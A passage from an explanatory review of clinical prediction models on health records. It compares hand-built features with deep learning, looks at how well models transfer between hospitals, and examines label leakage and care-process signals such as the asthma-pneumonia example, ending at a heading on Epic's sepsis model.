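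Purushotham and colleagues (2017) provide a better comparison in *Benchmark of Deep Learning Models on Large Healthcare MIMIC Datasets*. They gave a recurrent network only the 17 variables of SAPS II from the same database, and it reached 0.854 with 24 hours of data and 0.862 with 48 hours, as good as the network with 13,233 variables. The two teams selected their patients separately, so the comparison is only rough, but it suggests that the scores did badly here because they summarise their variables crudely, not because they had too few.

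Deasy and colleagues also found that the entries that best predicted death included instructions about whether to attempt resuscitation, the assignment of consent to a next of kin, and a visit by the priest. Staff make these entries when they already expect the patient to die. Such care-process signals raise the AUROC without giving clinicians new information, a problem that affects all models of this kind.

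The researchers called such entries tautologies and suggested that clinicians could ignore them, since their network ranks the inputs behind each prediction. That doesn't solve the problem, because a doctor who ignores the priest's visit in that ranking still sees a predicted risk that is partly based on it. The researchers did not report results for a network trained without these entries, so it is unclear how much of the 0.86 depends on them.

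### When both methods get the same inputs

Because the choice of inputs affects accuracy so much, the fairest test of learned features gives both methods the same inputs. The strongest such result for deep learning comes from surgery. *Dynamic Predictions of Postoperative Complications* (2020) compared neural networks with logistic regression on nine outcomes, before, during and after an operation. The inputs were identical except during the operation, when the networks received minute-by-minute vital signs and the regression received summary statistics.

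With all the data available after the operation, the networks predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.77 for regression. For sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the figures were 0.89 and 0.75. The networks were also more accurate than regression before the operation, when there was no time series to learn from. For example, their AUROC for predicting a long period on a ventilator was 0.91, compared with 0.84 for regression.

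Neural networks probably predict better than logistic regression before surgery because they use combinations of inputs. For example, a given kidney test result may be more worrying before one type of operation than another. Logistic regression gives each input a fixed weight, so it can't account for this unless someone adds the combination by hand. Neural networks and boosted trees both find combinations automatically, so a comparison with logistic regression alone can't show that deep learning was necessary.

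Other comparisons went the opposite way once researchers put more effort into the simple model. In *Stronger Baseline Models* (2024), Wolfrath, Wolfrath and colleagues reanalysed some well-cited medical prediction studies using carefully tuned regressions. One study had predicted death from COVID-19 with an autoencoder, a neural network that learned the patterns in survivors' data and flagged patients who didn't fit them. Its AUROC was around 0.70. Only 1.83% of the patients had died, and the original researchers hadn't adjusted their simple models for this. When Wolfrath and colleagues gave the deaths more weight in training, a logistic regression on the same 11 variables reached an AUROC of about 0.83.

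In a study of death after stomach cancer surgery, the published combination of models scored slightly higher than regression, 0.77 against 0.75. In another study, which predicted who would test positive for the coronavirus from seven yes-or-no inputs, boosted trees and regression performed almost identically. Wolfrath and colleagues picked their examples by journal, date and citations, so we can't use these cases to estimate how common weak baselines are. A 2019 review by Christodoulou and colleagues of 282 comparisons between machine learning and logistic regression in clinical prediction found no evidence that machine learning did better overall.

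Deep learning transformed image and speech recognition but adds little here, and Suttaket and colleagues suggest that this is because medicine has already done much of the feature engineering. A pixel means little on its own, so an image model has to build its own features. The blood test HbA1c summarises months of blood sugar in one number, and decades of research have shown that it identifies diabetes, so a network that receives it has little left to learn. Clinical datasets are also small. A hospital database may hold a few hundred thousand patients, of whom only a small percentage have the disease in question, while translation systems learn from tens of millions of sentence pairs. Finally, standard networks work best on evenly spaced data, but a patient's record mixes hourly blood pressures with monthly prescriptions.

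### Learning from patients without the outcome

Pretraining is meant to make up for a shortage of cases. A hospital may have only a few thousand patients with a particular outcome but millions of records, and a network can learn general patterns of illness and care from all of them. Developers then adapt the resulting health-record foundation model to particular predictions.

Steinberg and colleagues built an early model of this kind at Stanford from 3.4 million patient records. They treated a record as a sequence of days, each with its codes for diagnoses, procedures, drugs and laboratory tests, and trained a recurrent network to predict the codes in the sequence. They then used the network's internal summary of each patient as the input to a logistic regression or boosted trees. They compared this input with counts of the same codes on five predictions, including death in hospital, transfer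 to intensive care and an abnormal HbA1c result.

To make the comparison fair, they also tried more detailed versions of the counts. Some counted codes separately by how recent they were, and others added each code's parent categories, so that a patient with a specific type of diabetes also counted as having diabetes. They trained on data up to 2015 and tested on predictions from August 2016 to August 2017, which is closer to real use than a random split because hospitals change over time.

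Pretraining improved the AUROC by 3.5% on average, roughly the difference between 0.80 and 0.83. When few patients were available to train the final model, the average improvement was 19%. The benefit is therefore largest for rare outcomes and small hospitals, where models using counts do worst. Steinberg and colleagues did not compare models on whole records, because they left out laboratory results, vital signs and notes. The data showed that a test had been ordered but not its result.

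Pang, Jeanselme and colleagues (2025) wrote that researchers had little agreement on the clinical usefulness of larger models, because too few evaluations covered a wide enough range of meaningful tasks to show their benefit over conventional methods. In its 2026 results, TWICE only tied with boosted trees on average, which is consistent with the earlier studies.

A 2025 benchmark compared three ways of presenting a record to a model: as a grid of measurements over time, as a stream of coded events, and as text for language models with 8 to 20 billion parameters. It used intensive care stays from MIMIC-IV and longer-term records from Stanford. Models that read event streams did best. Among these, a descendant of Steinberg and colleagues' pretrained model was ahead when few patients were labelled, and boosted trees on simple counts became competitive as that number grew. The language models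 were small by 2026 standards, so their results are weak evidence of what a current model could do with a full chart.

### Accuracy at other hospitals

Nearly all of these results come from patients at the same hospitals that supplied the training data. Rajkomar and colleagues showed that their method worked at two health systems, but they trained a new model at each rather than transferring one between them. They acknowledged that a model that relies on many small details of one hospital's records may be hard to transfer.

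In *Comparison of deep learning and conventional methods for disease onset prediction*, John, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested how well models transfer between databases. They developed models on six databases from the United States, the Netherlands and South Korea, then tested them on eleven, adding data from Germany, Japan and three more American insurance databases. The models predicted dementia within five years, lung cancer within three years, and bipolar disorder within a year of a diagnosis of depression. The study compared two conventional methods (logistic regression with a lasso penalty, and boosted trees) with two neural networks, one of them a transformer.

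The conventional methods were generally more accurate, and their advantage was clearest on databases that were not used to train the models. Their probabilities were also better calibrated. When the researchers varied the amount of training data, the networks needed far more patients to reach the same performance. The databases differed greatly in size. For lung cancer, the largest had 5,937 cases among six million people, while Columbia's had 21 among 45,765.

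This doesn't settle whether whole records are better, because John and colleagues gave all four methods the same flattened table: age, sex, an index of other illnesses, and a yes or no for each diagnosis and drug in the previous year. The table leaves out the order of events, laboratory values and notes, from which a network might learn something that regression can't. The study shows that deep learning transfers worse when it has the same information as the other methods. A model given the whole record can also transfer badly, as TWICE did on MIMIC-IV.

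Models given chosen variables can also do poorly at a new hospital. In a 2019 competition to predict sepsis, teams received 40 variables on 40,336 patients from two hospitals, and the organisers tested their models on 24,819 patients from a third. The best teams used boosted trees. The winner had an AUROC of 0.868 in cross-validation on the first two hospitals, but Wolfrath and colleagues note that all of the top five teams got a negative score at the third. The score rewarded early warnings and penalised missed cases and false alarms, and a model that never raised an alarm would have scored zero.

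However, one comparison that Wolfrath and colleagues reran favours the simpler model. They trained a transformer and a logistic regression on 303 heart patients from Cleveland. The transformer was more accurate in Cleveland (90% against 87%), but the regression was more accurate on patients from other sites (74% against 70%) and had a higher AUROC there (0.80 against 0.77). The transformer had probably learned details specific to the Cleveland data.

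### Does it pay to drop inputs?

Whether removing inputs reduces accuracy depends on the setting. Roe and colleagues (2020), in *Feature engineering with clinical expert knowledge*, trained four types of model to predict death in patients with severe asthma, then reduced the laboratory inputs using a statistical score and clinicians' judgement. The simpler models predicted death almost as well. The statistical score was not a good substitute for the clinicians' judgement, because many of the input combinations it ranked highly made no clinical sense.

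In the 2025 benchmark, dropping variables that staff rarely recorded improved predictions in intensive care and made them worse in longer-term care. A plausible reason is that intensive care staff measure the important variables every few hours, so a rarely recorded variable is mostly blank and adds noise. In a record of years of outpatient visits, nearly every diagnosis is rare, and the one that matters may appear only once. A rule such as "drop anything recorded for fewer than 5% of patients" could therefore improve one model and make another worse, even if both were built from the same hospital's data.

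For some outcomes, neither the inputs nor the method makes much difference. *Machine Learning Prediction of 90-Day Readmission and Mortality in General Internal Medicine* found that logistic regression predicted readmission best of the methods tested, with an AUROC of only 0.645, while the best models for death reached about 0.82 in similar patients. Reviews of readmission models report AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.70 whatever the algorithm, probably because readmission depends heavily on things that hospitals don't record. Rajkomar and colleagues reached 0.76 to 0.77 for readmission, but even with 200,000 tokens per patient, their readmission model was much less accurate than their model for death.

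### Where the studies fall

The table below sorts the models by how many inputs they received and who built the features. John and colleagues flattened the data by hand before giving it to any network, so all four of their methods are in the lower left cell. For these methods, "all inputs" means only diagnoses and drugs.

| | People build the features | The model builds the features |
|---|---|---|
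| **Some inputs** | 28-variable score (Rajkomar and colleagues); SAPS II and OASIS, as tested by Deasy and colleagues; tuned regressions (Wolfrath and colleagues); reduced asthma models (Roe and colleagues) | Recurrent network on 17 variables (Purushotham and colleagues); networks for surgical patients (*Dynamic Predictions of Postoperative Complications*) |
| **All inputs** | Regressions on the full record, in the supplement (Rajkomar and colleagues); counts with boosted trees (Steinberg and colleagues); all four methods of John and colleagues | Three-network ensemble (Rajkomar and colleagues); network on 13,233 variables (Deasy and colleagues); pretrained network (Steinberg and colleagues) |

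The large gains for end-to-end learning all come from comparing the upper left cell with the lower right. In the bottom row, where both methods have the same rich inputs, the differences are around 0.03 or less, although pretraining helps more when there are few patients. The main exception is the surgical study, where the networks led by up to 0.15 with nearly the same inputs, but the regression they were compared with could not combine inputs by itself.

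A developer who has only a severity score today would therefore probably gain most by adding inputs, and can try that with boosted trees before building a neural network. The extra inputs also include the priest's visits and resuscitation orders. These contribute to the gain in the lower left cell as well as the lower right, because a regression on the full record learns from them as readily as a network does.

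## What happens when an input gives away the outcome?

When an input gives away the outcome, a model scores very well on past patients, but when a hospital uses it, it fails or predicts what clinicians already know. Machine learning researchers call this problem label leakage, because the "label" is the outcome that a model learns to predict. It affects models with 20 hand-picked inputs as well as models with thousands.

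### How the future gets into the data

A hospital record grows during a patient's stay, but researchers usually receive it after the stay has ended. A typical research table has one row per stay, and each column holds whatever the hospital had recorded by the end. The row doesn't show which columns were still empty on the first day.

Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, give the example of a patient who arrives with unexplained abdominal pain. Doctors later diagnose appendicitis. The patient goes into septic shock, in which an infection makes blood pressure fall dangerously, and after several days has a cardiac arrest and dies. The researchers don't say on which day each event happens, so the days in this timeline are illustrative:

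| Day | What happens | Diagnoses that staff know | Diagnosis codes in the research table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The patient arrives in pain | Unspecified abdominal pain | Appendicitis, septic shock, cardiac arrest |
| 2 | A scan shows the cause | Appendicitis | The same three |
| 4 | Blood pressure collapses | Appendicitis, septic shock | The same three |
| 6 | The heart stops and the patient dies | Appendicitis, septic shock, cardiac arrest | The same three |
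| After the stay | A coder reads the signed notes | | The coder assigns the three codes |

The last column is the same on every day because the table holds only the final codes. A developer who combines this column with day 1 vital signs to make a prediction on day 1 gives the model information from day 6.

### Why the test score rises and the gain disappears

In the training data, most patients with a code for cardiac arrest died, so the model gives the code a large weight. Holding back a test set doesn't expose the mistake, because coders also assigned the test patients' codes after the outcome was known.

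Suppose a test set contains 10 patients who died and 90 who survived, and a model without leaked inputs orders 80% of the 900 pairs correctly. The developer then adds a code that coders gave to six of the patients who died and to no survivors. Those six now rank above all 90 survivors, so 540 pairs are correct. If the model still orders 80% of the other 360 pairs correctly, that adds 288, and the AUROC rises from 0.80 to 828/900, or 0.92.

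When the hospital runs the model on day 1, nobody has assigned the code yet. In the training data, a blank meant that the patient had no cardiac arrest and was less likely to die, so the model now underestimates everyone's risk. The AUROC falls back to 0.80 at best. It may fall further, because the code accounted for six of the ten deaths, and learning the early warning signs in those patients would have done little to reduce the training error.

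An input can also be available in live use but mean something different than it did in the training records. Coders generally drop a symptom once a diagnosis explains it. In finished records, "unspecified abdominal pain" therefore remains mostly for patients whose doctors found nothing serious, and a model trained on those records would probably treat it as reassuring. In live use, the same entry also appears on day 1 for patients later diagnosed with appendicitis. In *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) state the general rule that a database's final values cannot stand in for the values clinicians could see earlier.

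Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos (2021), in *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning*, measured the effect of a single leaked input on real data. They predicted which patients with COVID-19 would go to intensive care, with and without an input for mechanical ventilation, which usually begins only after a patient is admitted to intensive care. Removing that input lowered the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.64 and the precision, the share of flagged patients who went to intensive care, from 0.49 to 0.17.

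External validation may also fail to reveal a leak. If coders at the second hospital also assign codes after discharge, its database contains the same leaked information, and the model's AUROC stays high. The AUROC drops only when the model runs on live records, or when researchers test it on what the record contained at the moment of each prediction.

### Predicting death from billing codes alone

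Ramadan and colleagues tested how well a model could predict death from diagnosis codes alone, without vital signs, laboratory results or drugs. They used 422,534 admissions of 180,640 patients in MIMIC-IV. About 2% of the admissions ended in death (8,573 deaths in the article's abstract, 8,417 in its results). They split the admissions by date into 70% for training, 10% for tuning and 20% for testing, and removed patients from the tuning and test sets if they also appeared in the training set.

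Logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.976 for predicting death in hospital, boosted trees 0.973 and a random forest 0.971. For comparison, the networks that Rajkomar and colleagues trained on whole records at two other health systems reached 0.93 to 0.95 a day after admission.

The codes that mattered most explain these scores. In the regression, a code for cardiac arrest multiplied the odds of death by about 220, one for brain death by 113 and one for palliative care by 98. For a patient with the average risk of 2%, multiplying the odds by 98 gives a risk of about 67%. The random forest relied most on palliative care and do-not-resuscitate status, and the boosted trees on do-not-resuscitate status and acute respiratory failure. Brain death is a form of death, so that code restates the outcome. The palliative care code usually means staff already expected the patient to die.

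Some leaks are less obvious. A superficial injury to the cornea was the 17th most important code for the boosted trees. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that clinicians tend to document such minor problems when a patient is stable, so the code is a sign of low risk. A doctor deleting codes that plainly mean death would probably leave that one in.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the 0.97 comes from leakage, because some codes describe conditions that staff know about from the start, such as diabetes or a broken leg. Measuring the leak would require training a second model on only those codes, which Ramadan and colleagues did not do. This is difficult with MIMIC, which stores only the final codes and not when they were entered. Codes from earlier admissions would be one substitute.

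The researchers also checked how common the practice is. In November 2024 they searched for studies that used MIMIC-III or MIMIC-IV and selected the 100 prediction-model studies with the most citations per year. Of these, 92 predicted something that happened during the same admission, and 37 of the 92 (40%) used diagnosis codes as inputs. Yet the creators of both versions of MIMIC explain in their documentation that the codes are assigned after discharge.

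Not all 37 studies necessarily reported badly inflated results, since a study whose codes mostly covered long-standing illnesses may have gained little from them. The sample also covers only well-cited work on one hospital's data. Ramadan and colleagues suspect that leakage is at least as common in studies of private hospital data, where other researchers can't check the documentation, but they acknowledge having no direct evidence.

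### Why "use nothing from the future" is not enough

One remedy is to give the model only what the record contained at the time of prediction. Researchers call this the "no time machine" rule, and it would have kept out the billing codes. Davis, Matheny and colleagues (2023), in *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care*, argue that avoiding leakage takes more nuance than this. They ask developers to consider the cadence, perspective and applicability of a model's predictions, which are broadly how often the model makes a prediction, whether it looks forward or back, and which patients the prediction is for. Whether an input counts as a leak can depend on these three things.

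A model that predicts once, at admission, has a single cut-off, but one that updates every hour has a new cut-off each time, so a test result that leaks the outcome at hour 3 may be a proper input at hour 30. Developers of repeated predictions also have to choose which hours to train on, and that choice alone can leak the outcome. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* describes a common mistake in predicting sepsis, in which researchers use the record from admission until onset for patients who developed sepsis but the whole stay for everyone else.

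Suppose a sepsis model is trained on records that stop at the onset of sepsis, or at the end of the stay for patients who never get it. These records give away the outcome even though they contain nothing from after onset. A long time since admission, or an entry about taking the patient off a ventilator, is a sign that the patient didn't get sepsis, because the records of patients with sepsis stop before the end of the stay. Deleting these inputs is a poor solution because a model can reasonably use both. The developer has to choose prediction times in a way that doesn't depend on the outcome.

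Some models are built to identify past events, so whether leakage is a problem depends on the model's purpose. Researchers often need to search old records for patients who had a disease that the hospital never coded. A discharge summary is a proper input for that task, but it would be a serious leak in a bedside warning system. Davis and colleagues give examples of both appropriate and inappropriate leakage.

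An input can be informative for some patients and give away the outcome for others, so it matters which patients a model is meant for. For example, a prescription for a blood pressure drug helps predict heart risk in a person with known high blood pressure. But if a model is supposed to predict who will develop high blood pressure, the same prescription suggests that a doctor has already diagnosed it.

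Even a developer who only needs the simple rule must know when each piece of information became available, and timestamps can be misleading. American hospitals mark whether each diagnosis was present on admission, but keeping only the diagnoses with this mark can still let in information from later in the stay. Ramadan and colleagues point out that coders add the mark after they have assigned the codes, and staff may have discovered the condition days after the patient arrived. A laboratory may also finish a test hours after a nurse takes the blood, and the result may reach the ward later still. Ramadan and colleagues recommend using the time at which the record system stored each item, and they want every article to state when its inputs become available.

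*Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* (2026) explains that a filter based on timestamps can miss leaks in free-text notes, because clinicians often write about a decision before anyone formally carries it out. *From Sentiment to Signal* gives the example of notes about comfort care or support for a bereaved family, which follow from a decision that staff have already taken. It recommends repeating the analysis without the last 24 hours of each admission, and again without the last 48. For patients who die, this may also remove warning signs that a useful model should learn.

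### A blood pressure drug that predicts high blood pressure

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction of Incident Hypertension Within the Next Year*, used records covering almost 95% of the population of Maine to predict who would receive a first diagnosis of hypertension, or high blood pressure, in the following year. They excluded everyone who already had a recorded diagnosis. They tested each of 15,280 inputs for a statistical relationship with the outcome and kept 798. Boosted trees then used 169 of these, including 98 medicines. The AUROC was 0.917 on the 823,627 people used to build the model and 0.870 on 680,810 people from the next year. Ye and colleagues reported that the model was running in Maine.

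Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues found that five of the top six inputs ranked in the article's appendix were common drugs for high blood pressure (lisinopril, hydrochlorothiazide, enalapril, amlodipine and losartan). The article had emphasised age, chronic disease and mental illness, which were not near the top.

A patient can enter the data in this way if, for example, a doctor finds high blood pressure in November 2014 and prescribes lisinopril, but no diagnosis code reaches the record until a visit in February 2015. The record then shows no hypertension in 2014 and a new case in 2015. A model that correctly predicts this diagnosis has only detected that the code was missing.

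The no-time-machine rule doesn't prevent this, because the prescription was already in the record at the time of prediction. For the same reason, the gain persists in use, unlike the gain from billing codes. The model did well on the next year's patients because doctors were still prescribing before the code appeared. But the model is less useful because, as the critics note, a doctor who sees a hypertension drug on the list can infer the disease without it.

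The drugs may also carry some information about hypertension that has not yet developed. Doctors prescribe lisinopril for heart failure and losartan for kidney disease in people with diabetes, and some of those patients will develop hypertension later. Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues asked for the AUROC without the leaked inputs, which would show how much of the 0.870 depended on them.

A statistical filter and a tree algorithm, not a person, picked these five drugs. A clinician who read through the 98 medicines would probably have noticed the problem.

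### Leaks in short lists that experts chose

Expert selection can also introduce leaks, because experts choose inputs that are relevant to a disease, and the most relevant inputs are often the ones that define it. *Label leakage unmasked* examines public datasets for autism screening, in which a person's score on a short questionnaire determines the label. Models given the questionnaire answers only have to reconstruct the scoring rule. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a systematic review, found that many studies gave their models the kidney tests that doctors use to define or stage the disease. Such a model may be useful for sorting records automatically, but its high AUROC is not evidence that it can predict kidney disease early.

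*Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models* (Narain, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes a model for finding past cases of acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS) in MIMIC-IV records. ARDS is a severe lung injury that hospitals often leave out of diagnosis codes. An expert clinician read the notes, radiology reports and heart scan reports of 1,953 patients with respiratory failure and judged that 1,030 of them had ARDS. The researchers chose 21 inputs by hand, including oxygen levels, urine output, time on a ventilator and six groups of lung disease. The model first turns these into 14 "concepts" that a clinician can check, such as a severity score for each organ, and then predicts ARDS from those.

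Narain and colleagues concluded that curated clinical variables can act as shortcuts if they stand in for the label. Their example is the ratio of oxygen in the blood to oxygen in the air the patient breathes, because doctors recognise ARDS partly by a value below 300.

The diagnosis groups are another likely leak, which the researchers don't discuss. They call the six groups "pre-existing" conditions but built them from the diagnosis codes of hospital admissions. The group "other respiratory diseases" covers codes J80 to J99, and J80 is the code for ARDS itself. If the researchers included codes from the current stay, the ARDS diagnosis was among the inputs, labeled as medical history. The effect was probably small, since the same group also includes respiratory failure, which every patient in the study had. Without the notes, the model classified only 69% of patients correctly, so if there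 was a leak, it did not produce a suspiciously high score.

To reduce the model's dependence on such variables, Narain and colleagues used a language model to answer eight yes-or-no questions from the discharge summaries, radiology reports and heart scan reports, such as whether the patient had pneumonia and whether the text suggested ARDS. Accuracy rose from 69% to 79%. The researchers argue that the notes are less prone to leakage because clinicians wrote them independently of the study's labels. But the expert who assigned the labels had also read the notes, so the labels and the language model's answers were based partly on the same evidence. Asking directly about ARDS was not the main source of the gain, since that question alone raised accuracy to 73%, while the pneumonia question alone raised it to 76%.

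The researchers also report that the notes reduced leakage, but their main measure, the mutual information between predicted and true labels, goes up whenever predictions improve. Of two more specific measures, one barely changed and the other improved. Using discharge summaries is legitimate for labelling old records but could not work for a patient on the second day in intensive care, who would not have one yet. The researchers leave training on time-limited data to future work.

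Selecting inputs can also leak information about the outcome. If a developer uses all the patients to find the inputs most related to the outcome before setting some aside for testing, the test patients' data have influenced which inputs were chosen. With 148 women and 300 candidate blood lipids, as in the diabetes study, a lipid that correlated with diabetes only by chance would look predictive in the test set, because the test patients contributed to that correlation. Developers avoid this by setting the test patients aside before selecting inputs.

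### What leakage means for curated and uncurated models

Information about the outcome can leak into both curated and uncurated models. If a model reads timestamped events, its developer can exclude everything recorded after the moment of prediction. This works for diagnosis codes too if the developer dates them to discharge, as Lyu and colleagues did. Hand-built summaries often lose this protection because they drop the timestamps. Several of Narain and colleagues' inputs describe the entire stay, such as the worst oxygen ratio and the total minutes on a ventilator. The table doesn't show whether the worst ratio occurred before or after the moment of prediction.

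Uncurated models lack the protection of a person who reads the list of inputs. A developer with 17 variables can ask a nurse or a coder when and why each one enters the record, but that is impractical for the 13,233 variables in Deasy and colleagues' network. One strong leak can be enough to spoil a model, and a leak becomes more likely as inputs are added. If, for illustration, each input had an independent 1% chance of being a leak, a model with 17 inputs would have a 16% chance of containing at least one, and a model with 169 would have an 82% chance. A model with 13,233 would contain about 130 leaks.

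Software can only partly replace a person who checks the inputs for leaks. Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues argue that no statistical method can identify leakage, because the data look the same whether an input causes the outcome, warns of it or records it. Someone has to know how each input comes to be related to the outcome over time. Automatic selection can make that person's work easier. It cut Ye and colleagues' list from 15,280 inputs to 169, and because strong leaks are also strong predictors, five of the top six inputs were leaks. Weak leaks, such as the code for an injured cornea, are much harder to spot from a ranking.

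## What happens when an input records what clinicians did?

A model that learns from clinicians' actions predicts well as long as clinicians keep acting the same way. Problems arise when a hospital uses the predictions to change care. Doctors may then withhold the treatment that made a group of patients look low-risk, or be alerted to an infection they are already treating.

Care-process signals are available at the time of prediction, so the no-time-machine rule allows them, as it allowed the blood pressure drugs in the Maine model. Patients with a blood culture order do have sepsis more often, but the order predicts sepsis only because a doctor suspected it.

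Clinicians' decisions can also distort an input that describes only the patient. The best-known example is asthma.

### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large American project from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which patients with pneumonia would die. Doctors would then admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home, which is cheaper and often safer because hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems.

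Neural networks were the most accurate method. On one dataset they reached an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, and on another they led by about 0.02. The project also tested a less accurate method that produced readable rules. According to one rule, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than those without.

Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment there worked well. Caruana (2017) adds in a set of slides that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner.

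The team inferred that the neural network had learned that asthma lowers risk, because a simpler method had found this pattern in the same data. They knew several possible repairs, such as removing the asthma input, retraining without the asthma patients, or relabelling all of those patients as having died. They rejected the network because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. For example, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, the network might recommend sending them home. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same pattern about asthma, but they could correct that by changing a single weight.

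Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets with a model that was both accurate and readable. The data covered 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 (10.9%) died, and 46 inputs from medical history, physical examination, laboratory tests and chest X-rays. The model adds up a separate contribution from each input and from a few pairs of inputs:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{(i,j)} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

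Here *p* is the probability of death and each *f* is a curve, or a heat map for a pair of inputs, that a doctor can look at. The final model had 46 curves and 10 heat maps. Its AUROC on 4,352 test patients was 0.857, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees, 0.846 for random forests and 0.843 for logistic regression.

The new model also learned that asthma lowers risk, which its developers could see on the asthma curve. They proposed either setting the curve to zero or having an expert redraw it so that asthma raises risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower risk, and the researchers suspected the same cause. Nobody had noticed these patterns in the 1990s. In a later abstract for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana explains that the old method had produced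 no rules about chest pain or heart disease, so the team had no warning.

### Would removing the asthma input have helped?

To illustrate the reversal with invented numbers, suppose that without intensive treatment, pneumonia kills 20% of patients with asthma and 10% of those without it. Intensive treatment cuts the risk for patients with asthma to 5%, and the hospital gives it to all of them and to nobody else.

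| | Risk in the hospital's data | Risk without intensive treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with asthma | 5% | 20% |
| Patients without asthma | 10% | 10% |

A model trained on this hospital's data correctly learns that patients with asthma die half as often as those without it. If the hospital then sends home the patients with the lowest predicted risk, those with asthma go first, and their risk of death rises to 20%. Among 1,000 such patients, 200 would die instead of 50.

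Lasko, Strobl and Stead argue in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* that the core problem was what the model predicted, rather than the asthma input. The model estimated how likely a patient was to survive with usual inpatient care, but doctors wanted to know how likely the patient was to survive if sent home. The original model's developers had stated their assumption that the two probabilities would be similar for patients with a low risk of dying in hospital, but this does not hold for patients with asthma. Lasko and colleagues criticise the 2015 team for adjusting the model's weights by hand instead of pointing this out.

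In the invented example, removing the asthma input makes the model less dangerous but doesn't fix it. If 10% of the patients have asthma, the average death rate in the data is 9.5%, and the model now predicts that rate for everyone. It no longer ranks patients with asthma as the safest to send home, but its prediction is still less than half their risk of death if sent home.

With real data, other inputs would also carry information about asthma. The 46 inputs include wheezing and chronic lung disease, and Caruana and colleagues note that removing an input and retraining changes the curves of related inputs. Removing asthma would therefore probably shift some of its apparent protective effect to wheezing.

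An expert can correct the model by redrawing its curve for asthma, but only if they already know the correct value. The curves are measured in log odds. In the invented data, patients with asthma score −0.75 relative to patients without it, while the correct value for a patient at home is +0.81. Setting the curve to zero gives patients with asthma a risk of about 10%. The correct risk at home is 20%, and the expert has to get that number from another source because every patient with asthma in the data received intensive treatment.

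For the same reason, asking the right question would not have been enough. To estimate the risk at home, a developer needs data on patients with asthma who stayed at home. Suppose doctors had sent one in ten home because their symptoms were mild, and 8% of these died. The model would then estimate the risk at home at 8%, even if 20% of all patients with asthma would have died at home. To correct this, the developer would need to know why doctors chose as they did. A randomised trial would solve the problem, but Caruana and colleagues point out that varying care for this purpose is usually unethical.

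Lasko and colleagues are right that removing the input would not have fixed the model, but examining inputs one by one can still help. If clinicians treated all patients alike, patients' ranking by risk in hospital might be a reasonable guide to their ranking by risk at home. The hospital ranking fails as a guide for groups that clinicians treat differently, and a doctor who reads through 46 inputs can identify many of those groups. Lasko and colleagues themselves credit the readable model with exposing the problem.

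The right choice also depends on what the hospital wants to predict. If it wants to forecast inpatient deaths under current practice, it should keep the asthma input, because 5% is the correct forecast in that case.

### What the timing of a blood test reveals

The pneumonia data contained a more direct trace of clinicians' behaviour. One input was blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, and the dataset recorded a zero when nobody had measured it. The model gave patients with a zero a lower risk, probably because doctors don't usually order the test for people who look healthy. Statisticians call this informative missingness, meaning that the absence of a value is itself informative about the patient. (The random values that predicted death in the Los Angeles experiment benefited from a similar effect.)

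Sicker patients also have fuller records. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (*Hidden in plain sight*, 2014) studied 10,000 patients who received anaesthesia at a New York medical centre and two affiliated hospitals. Compared with patients in the healthiest class of a standard physical health scale, those in the fourth class had 5 times as many days with laboratory results and nearly 7 times as many days with medication orders.

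Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured how well records of what clinicians did predict survival. They studied 272 types of laboratory test in all 669,452 patients aged up to 89 who visited two large Boston hospitals over one year in 2005 and 2006, and checked who was alive three years later.

Having an order for a test, whatever the result, was associated with survival for 233 of the 272 types of test, after adjusting for age, sex and race. For 211 of them, patients with an order were more likely to die. The other 22 were mostly tests that doctors order at routine checkups, such as cholesterol, and patients with an order for one of these were more likely to survive.

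The researchers also compared how well a test's result and its timing predicted survival. Timing meant the hour, the day of the week and the time since the patient's previous test of the same type. For 174 types of test, the result, the timing or both improved on a prediction from age, sex and race alone. Timing predicted survival better than the result did for 118 of these (68%).

The timing of a white blood cell count, which doctors use to look for infection, can help predict survival. Among patients tested at 4 am with a normal count, 85.4% survived three years. Among those tested at 4 pm, 93.0% survived with an abnormally low count and 91.4% with an abnormally high one. Doctors rarely test healthy people in the middle of the night. Similarly, only 78.9% of patients survived if they had a normal count less than a day after a previous test. A repeat that soon usually means that a doctor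 is worried.

Timing may not matter more than test results in a full clinical model, because Agniel and colleagues deliberately used simple models with one type of test at a time. Some, but not all, of the link between the hour of a test and survival arose because the hour helps separate patients in hospital from those visiting a clinic. A model that already has an input showing that the patient is in intensive care would gain less from timing.

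Care-process signals are also hard to remove. A developer can delete all the order inputs from a whole-record model, but the timestamps of the results and the gaps between them remain. Filling the gaps with estimated values doesn't fully solve this either. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) used a neural network to fill in missing laboratory values, but acknowledges that its prediction model could still partially detect which tests doctors had ordered. The paper measured how much this contributed to the predictions.

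If a hospital starts taking blood from every inpatient at 4 am, a model that has learned to associate tests at that hour with sicker patients will overestimate their risk. The cause is easier to find if "hour of test" is on a short list of inputs.

### Epic's sepsis model

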